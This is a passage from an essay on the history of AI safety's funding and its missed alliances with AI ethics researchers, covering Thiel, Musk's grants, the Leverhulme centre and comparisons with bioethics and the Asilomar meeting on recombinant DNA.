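Governments paid for some early work, though usually not on AI. From 2006 to 2008, the European Union funded the Oxford institute's first major project, which studied the ethics of human enhancement. The European Research Council later gave €2 million for research on decision-making under extreme uncertainty. Such funders like subjects that have prestige and a track record and clearly belong to one discipline, and Sandberg says his institute had none of these advantages when it began. Its staff sometimes took on less relevant research because they needed the money.

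Public funding for the enhancement project pulled AI safety away from subjects that AI ethics cares about. European taxpayers, not Thiel, paid for Bostrom's institute to study improving human minds, the part of transhumanism that Gebru and Torres trace to eugenics.

The United States had much more money for AI, but Hibbard pointed out that the largest source was the Department of Defense. Advocates who took that money would have faced objections to military funding instead. Meredith Whittaker, who organised Google's staff against a military drone contract, would have been no less hostile to researchers on a Pentagon grant.

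Foundations were more promising. The Singularity Institute's 2011 plan included applying to foundations that supported work on the safety of synthetic biology and nanotechnology, though it set no budget or target for these applications. The institute was spending about $500,000 a year, a modest sum for a large foundation. But it had few academic publications, as Karnofsky had pointed out that February, and an officer at Ford or MacArthur would presumably have shared his doubts.

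The best example of what foundation money could do came at the end of the period, in 2016, when the Leverhulme Trust, whose wealth comes from soap, gave £10 million for a Cambridge-led centre on the future of intelligence, with Oxford as a partner. The centre studied AI's present effects as well as its distant ones, and its director, Stephen Cave, became one of the first people to argue in print for closing the divide. Cave may have held that view whoever funded him, but the centre did not depend on a technology billionaire's approval. By then, though, Open Philanthropy was already making grants, and it soon offered far more money.

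### Possible allies before and after 2014

Before about 2014, AI safety advocates had no organised AI ethics community to join. A few scholars had done important work. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum analysed bias in computer systems in 1996, and in 2013 Latanya Sweeney showed that searches for names common among black people brought up more advertisements suggesting an arrest. But the field had no regular conference or research institute, and Gebru was still a student, so it would be unfair to blame Yudkowsky for not allying with AI ethics in 2005.

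Machine ethicists were other possible allies. The AAAI held a symposium on machine ethics in 2005, to which Hibbard submitted his essay. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who wrote a book on the subject for Oxford University Press, also followed the association's panel on their blog. *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Wallach and Allen, 2009) reported the panel's membership and aims. But machine ethicists mostly asked how to make an artificial agent behave morally. An alliance with them would have made AI safety more respectable among philosophers without connecting it to people harmed by biased software.

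Transhumanism also had a large left wing. James Hughes, who founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies with Bostrom in 2005, surveyed the World Transhumanist Association three times and found that left-wing members outnumbered conservatives and libertarians by two to one. In a 2007 talk published by the institute, he proposed licensing machine minds with capacities as dangerous as weapons and putting anything more dangerous under democratic control.

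In 2012, Hughes wrote that libertarians and believers in the singularity had set out to take over the association's board in 2009 and had pushed the left out. He thought Thiel's philanthropy then helped them to dominate the movement. Hughes was on the losing side, so he may exaggerate Thiel's importance. But his account is evidence from the time, ten years before Gebru's article, that a donor's money could strengthen one faction at the expense of people whom AI ethics researchers might have found easier to work with.

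Even the easier alliances would not have been easy to form, because some critics had no more patience with egalitarian transhumanists than with Thiel's. A left-wing blogger was already mocking Hughes in February 2009, in *James Hughes Flogs for Robot Cult* (2009), even while sympathising with his personal views on two of the points at issue.

The Singularity Institute's 2011 list of friendly communities consisted of humanists, critical thinkers and "optimal philanthropy", an early name for what became effective altruism. The institute chose them because they shared its values, which is a sensible way for a small group to find supporters but produces supporters who resemble the group.

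An alliance with AI ethics first became practical in 2014, when researchers on fairness in machine learning began to hold workshops. The AAAI panel had already provided a model by bringing near-term, long-term and legal questions into one project, and in the same year *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) announced a long-running study at Stanford that grew out of the panel. In January 2015, AI safety gained money it could share. Musk's first grant round, with Open Philanthropy's addition, came to about $7.2 million. Five per cent of that, roughly $360,000, would have been a large sum for a field that consisted of a few workshops, and slightly more than the Ford Foundation later gave Gebru's institute in a year.

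Crawford's essay appeared in June 2016, so this opportunity lasted about two years. AI safety's funders missed it because they were looking for neglected work on catastrophe, and work on biased software didn't fit. Their decision was reasonable given their view of the risks, but they made it themselves. No one has shown that Musk told the Future of Life Institute to avoid the subject.

Grants for research on bias would have weakened the oldest complaint, that all the money was going to the wrong problem. The grants would probably have done most to win over researchers such as Deborah Raji and Arvind Narayanan, who later worked with AI safety people anyway. Gebru would have been harder to persuade, because she had thought the idea of AGI ridiculous since before OpenAI existed, and she might have seen Musk's money as an attempt to buy her silence.

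### Proposals to bridge the divide

Researchers began to propose an alliance in print soon after the opportunity had passed. In 2018 Seth Baum, who ran a small institute on global catastrophic risk, argued in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* that the division between these factions mattered less than the one between people who build AI for its intellectual interest and people who want it to benefit society. Near-term and long-term researchers could both belong to the second group and campaign for the same norms and policies. He thought they should often emphasise near-term problems, because more people cared about those.

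Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made a shorter appeal in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019, calling the split a mistake and asking for more attention to the connections between the two sets of concerns. Ó hÉigeartaigh had helped run Bostrom's institute at Oxford before becoming the founding director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas offered the most practical version in 2021. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same policy for different reasons without trying to settle them. A civil rights lawyer and someone who fears extinction could both support compulsory testing of AI systems without agreeing on the tests' main purpose.

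These proposals did not prevent the attacks of 2022 and 2023, but Stix and Maas seem to have been right about what could work. People from both fields joined campaigns in 2025 and 2026, and most of that cooperation didn't require agreement about superintelligence. There is no sign that the 2021 paper inspired those campaigns, whose organisers had ordinary political reasons to look for partners.

Policy agreements also don't address much of what made people angry. Two groups can support the same law while one has a hundred times the other's budget and thinks the other's concerns are less important. Baum goes further and asks people to change whom they see as their own side, but a journal article can hardly make that happen.

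Effective altruists also noticed the growing hostility. One asked on the EA Forum how to deal with researchers in "AI for social justice", such as Gebru, Crawford and Margaret Mitchell. The poster thought these researchers should be natural allies, and that Gebru and Mitchell deserved as much support as possible after Google dismissed them. But the poster doubted that Gebru was open to persuasion, since she was already attacking longtermism on Twitter, and suggested replying to such posts mainly for the benefit of other readers. The sympathy seems sincere, but by this stage a well-disposed effective altruist thought of Gebru partly as an opponent in a public debate.

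### Bioethics, cryonics and recombinant DNA

Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI before he joined Open Philanthropy, studied how other young fields grew and looked for cases that resembled research on AI risk. Open Philanthropy published his report, *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, in 2017, too late to guide the choices early advocates made in the previous decade.

Bioethics is the best evidence that older foundations could have built a field like AI safety. Between the late 1960s and the end of the 1970s, the Rockefeller and Kennedy foundations and other funders spent perhaps $10 million to $20 million on the field, paying for institutes, fellowships and a journal. When courts and government commissions needed experts on medical ethics, they turned to the philosophers and theologians these funders had supported. But bioethicists were responding to scandals that had already happened,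 such as the Tuskegee experiment, in which researchers left black men with syphilis untreated. In 2005, AI safety advocates had no comparable scandals to respond to. AI ethics researchers did by 2016, so their field resembles early bioethics much more closely in this respect.

Respectable funding didn't make bioethicists popular with doctors either. Many doctors were annoyed that outsiders had taken over a subject they considered their own. AI ethics researchers who watched effective altruists' policy fellows arrive in Congress had a similar grievance, and they might have felt some of it even if the Rockefeller Foundation had paid the fellows' salaries.

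Cryonics, the freezing of people in the hope of reviving them later, went much worse. So did molecular nanotechnology, the proposal to build machines that assemble objects atom by atom. Advocates of both went to the popular press before they had done much science, and were dismissive of neighbouring fields. Biologists who studied freezing shut cryonicists out of their professional societies, and chemists kept their distance from molecular nanotechnology. AI safety drew on the same futurist circles, so these cases suggest that a loud public campaign in 2005 might have backfired. Muehlhauser was very uncertain whether the hostility had made much difference, though, since both technologies may have been unworkable. AI turned out to work, and many of the scientists who had dismissed the warnings began to take them more seriously.

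A more flattering comparison is with the biologists who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on rules for recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genes from different organisms. The AAAI panel chose to meet in the same place. But as Horvitz and Selman explained, the biologists had an urgent problem, because they had recently learned to alter genes and had already paused the work, whereas AI researchers in 2009 thought their field's progress had been, if anything, disappointing. The biologists were also restricting their own work, while the people most worried about AI had no experiments to stop and no authority over the researchers who did.

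### Taking the money without the network

There is a strong case that the early advocates had no other realistic backers or allies before 2014. The scientists who would have judged their grant applications thought the danger was remote, and AI ethics was not yet a field. Technology enthusiasts were nearly the only people who took smarter-than-human machines seriously enough to pay for work on controlling them. Without Thiel's money, the Singularity Institute might have closed before AI ethics researchers had heard of it.

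The case for an alternative rests on 2014 to 2016, and on choices that would have required little sacrifice at any time. By 2015 AI researchers had become more receptive, the Leverhulme Trust was willing to pay, and AI safety had millions of dollars to distribute. Hibbard had shown in 2003 that someone could fear superintelligence while distrusting the rich and respecting voters. The institute's leaders knew of the idea, since they had read his proposal and debated it for weeks.

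Much of this debate fails to separate the effect of donors' money from that of donors' friends. Martin funded the Oxford institute, but its circle included Yudkowsky's friends, and critics attacked it as fiercely as they attacked MIRI. Refusing Thiel's money would therefore probably have changed little if advocates had kept the same forums, recruits and opinions about democracy. They might have changed more by inviting different people, even while keeping the money. For example, they could have asked Crawford to help choose Musk's grantees in 2015, and they could have treated politicians and ordinary voters as worth persuading. Neither step would have required them to give up any funding, though Musk or Thiel might have lost interest in a movement that did such things.

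Funding and alliances are still hard to keep separate for long, because a group that depends on a few rich people has reasons to seek their company and avoid embarrassing them. Muehlhauser's report describes how conservative lawyers in the United States dealt with a similar problem. In 1980 one of their own advisers told them to depend less on business donors, who were losing them the moral high ground, and several foundations changed what they funded as a result. Muehlhauser published the report on Open Philanthropy's website in April 2017, as Open Philanthropy was becoming AI safety's main funder.
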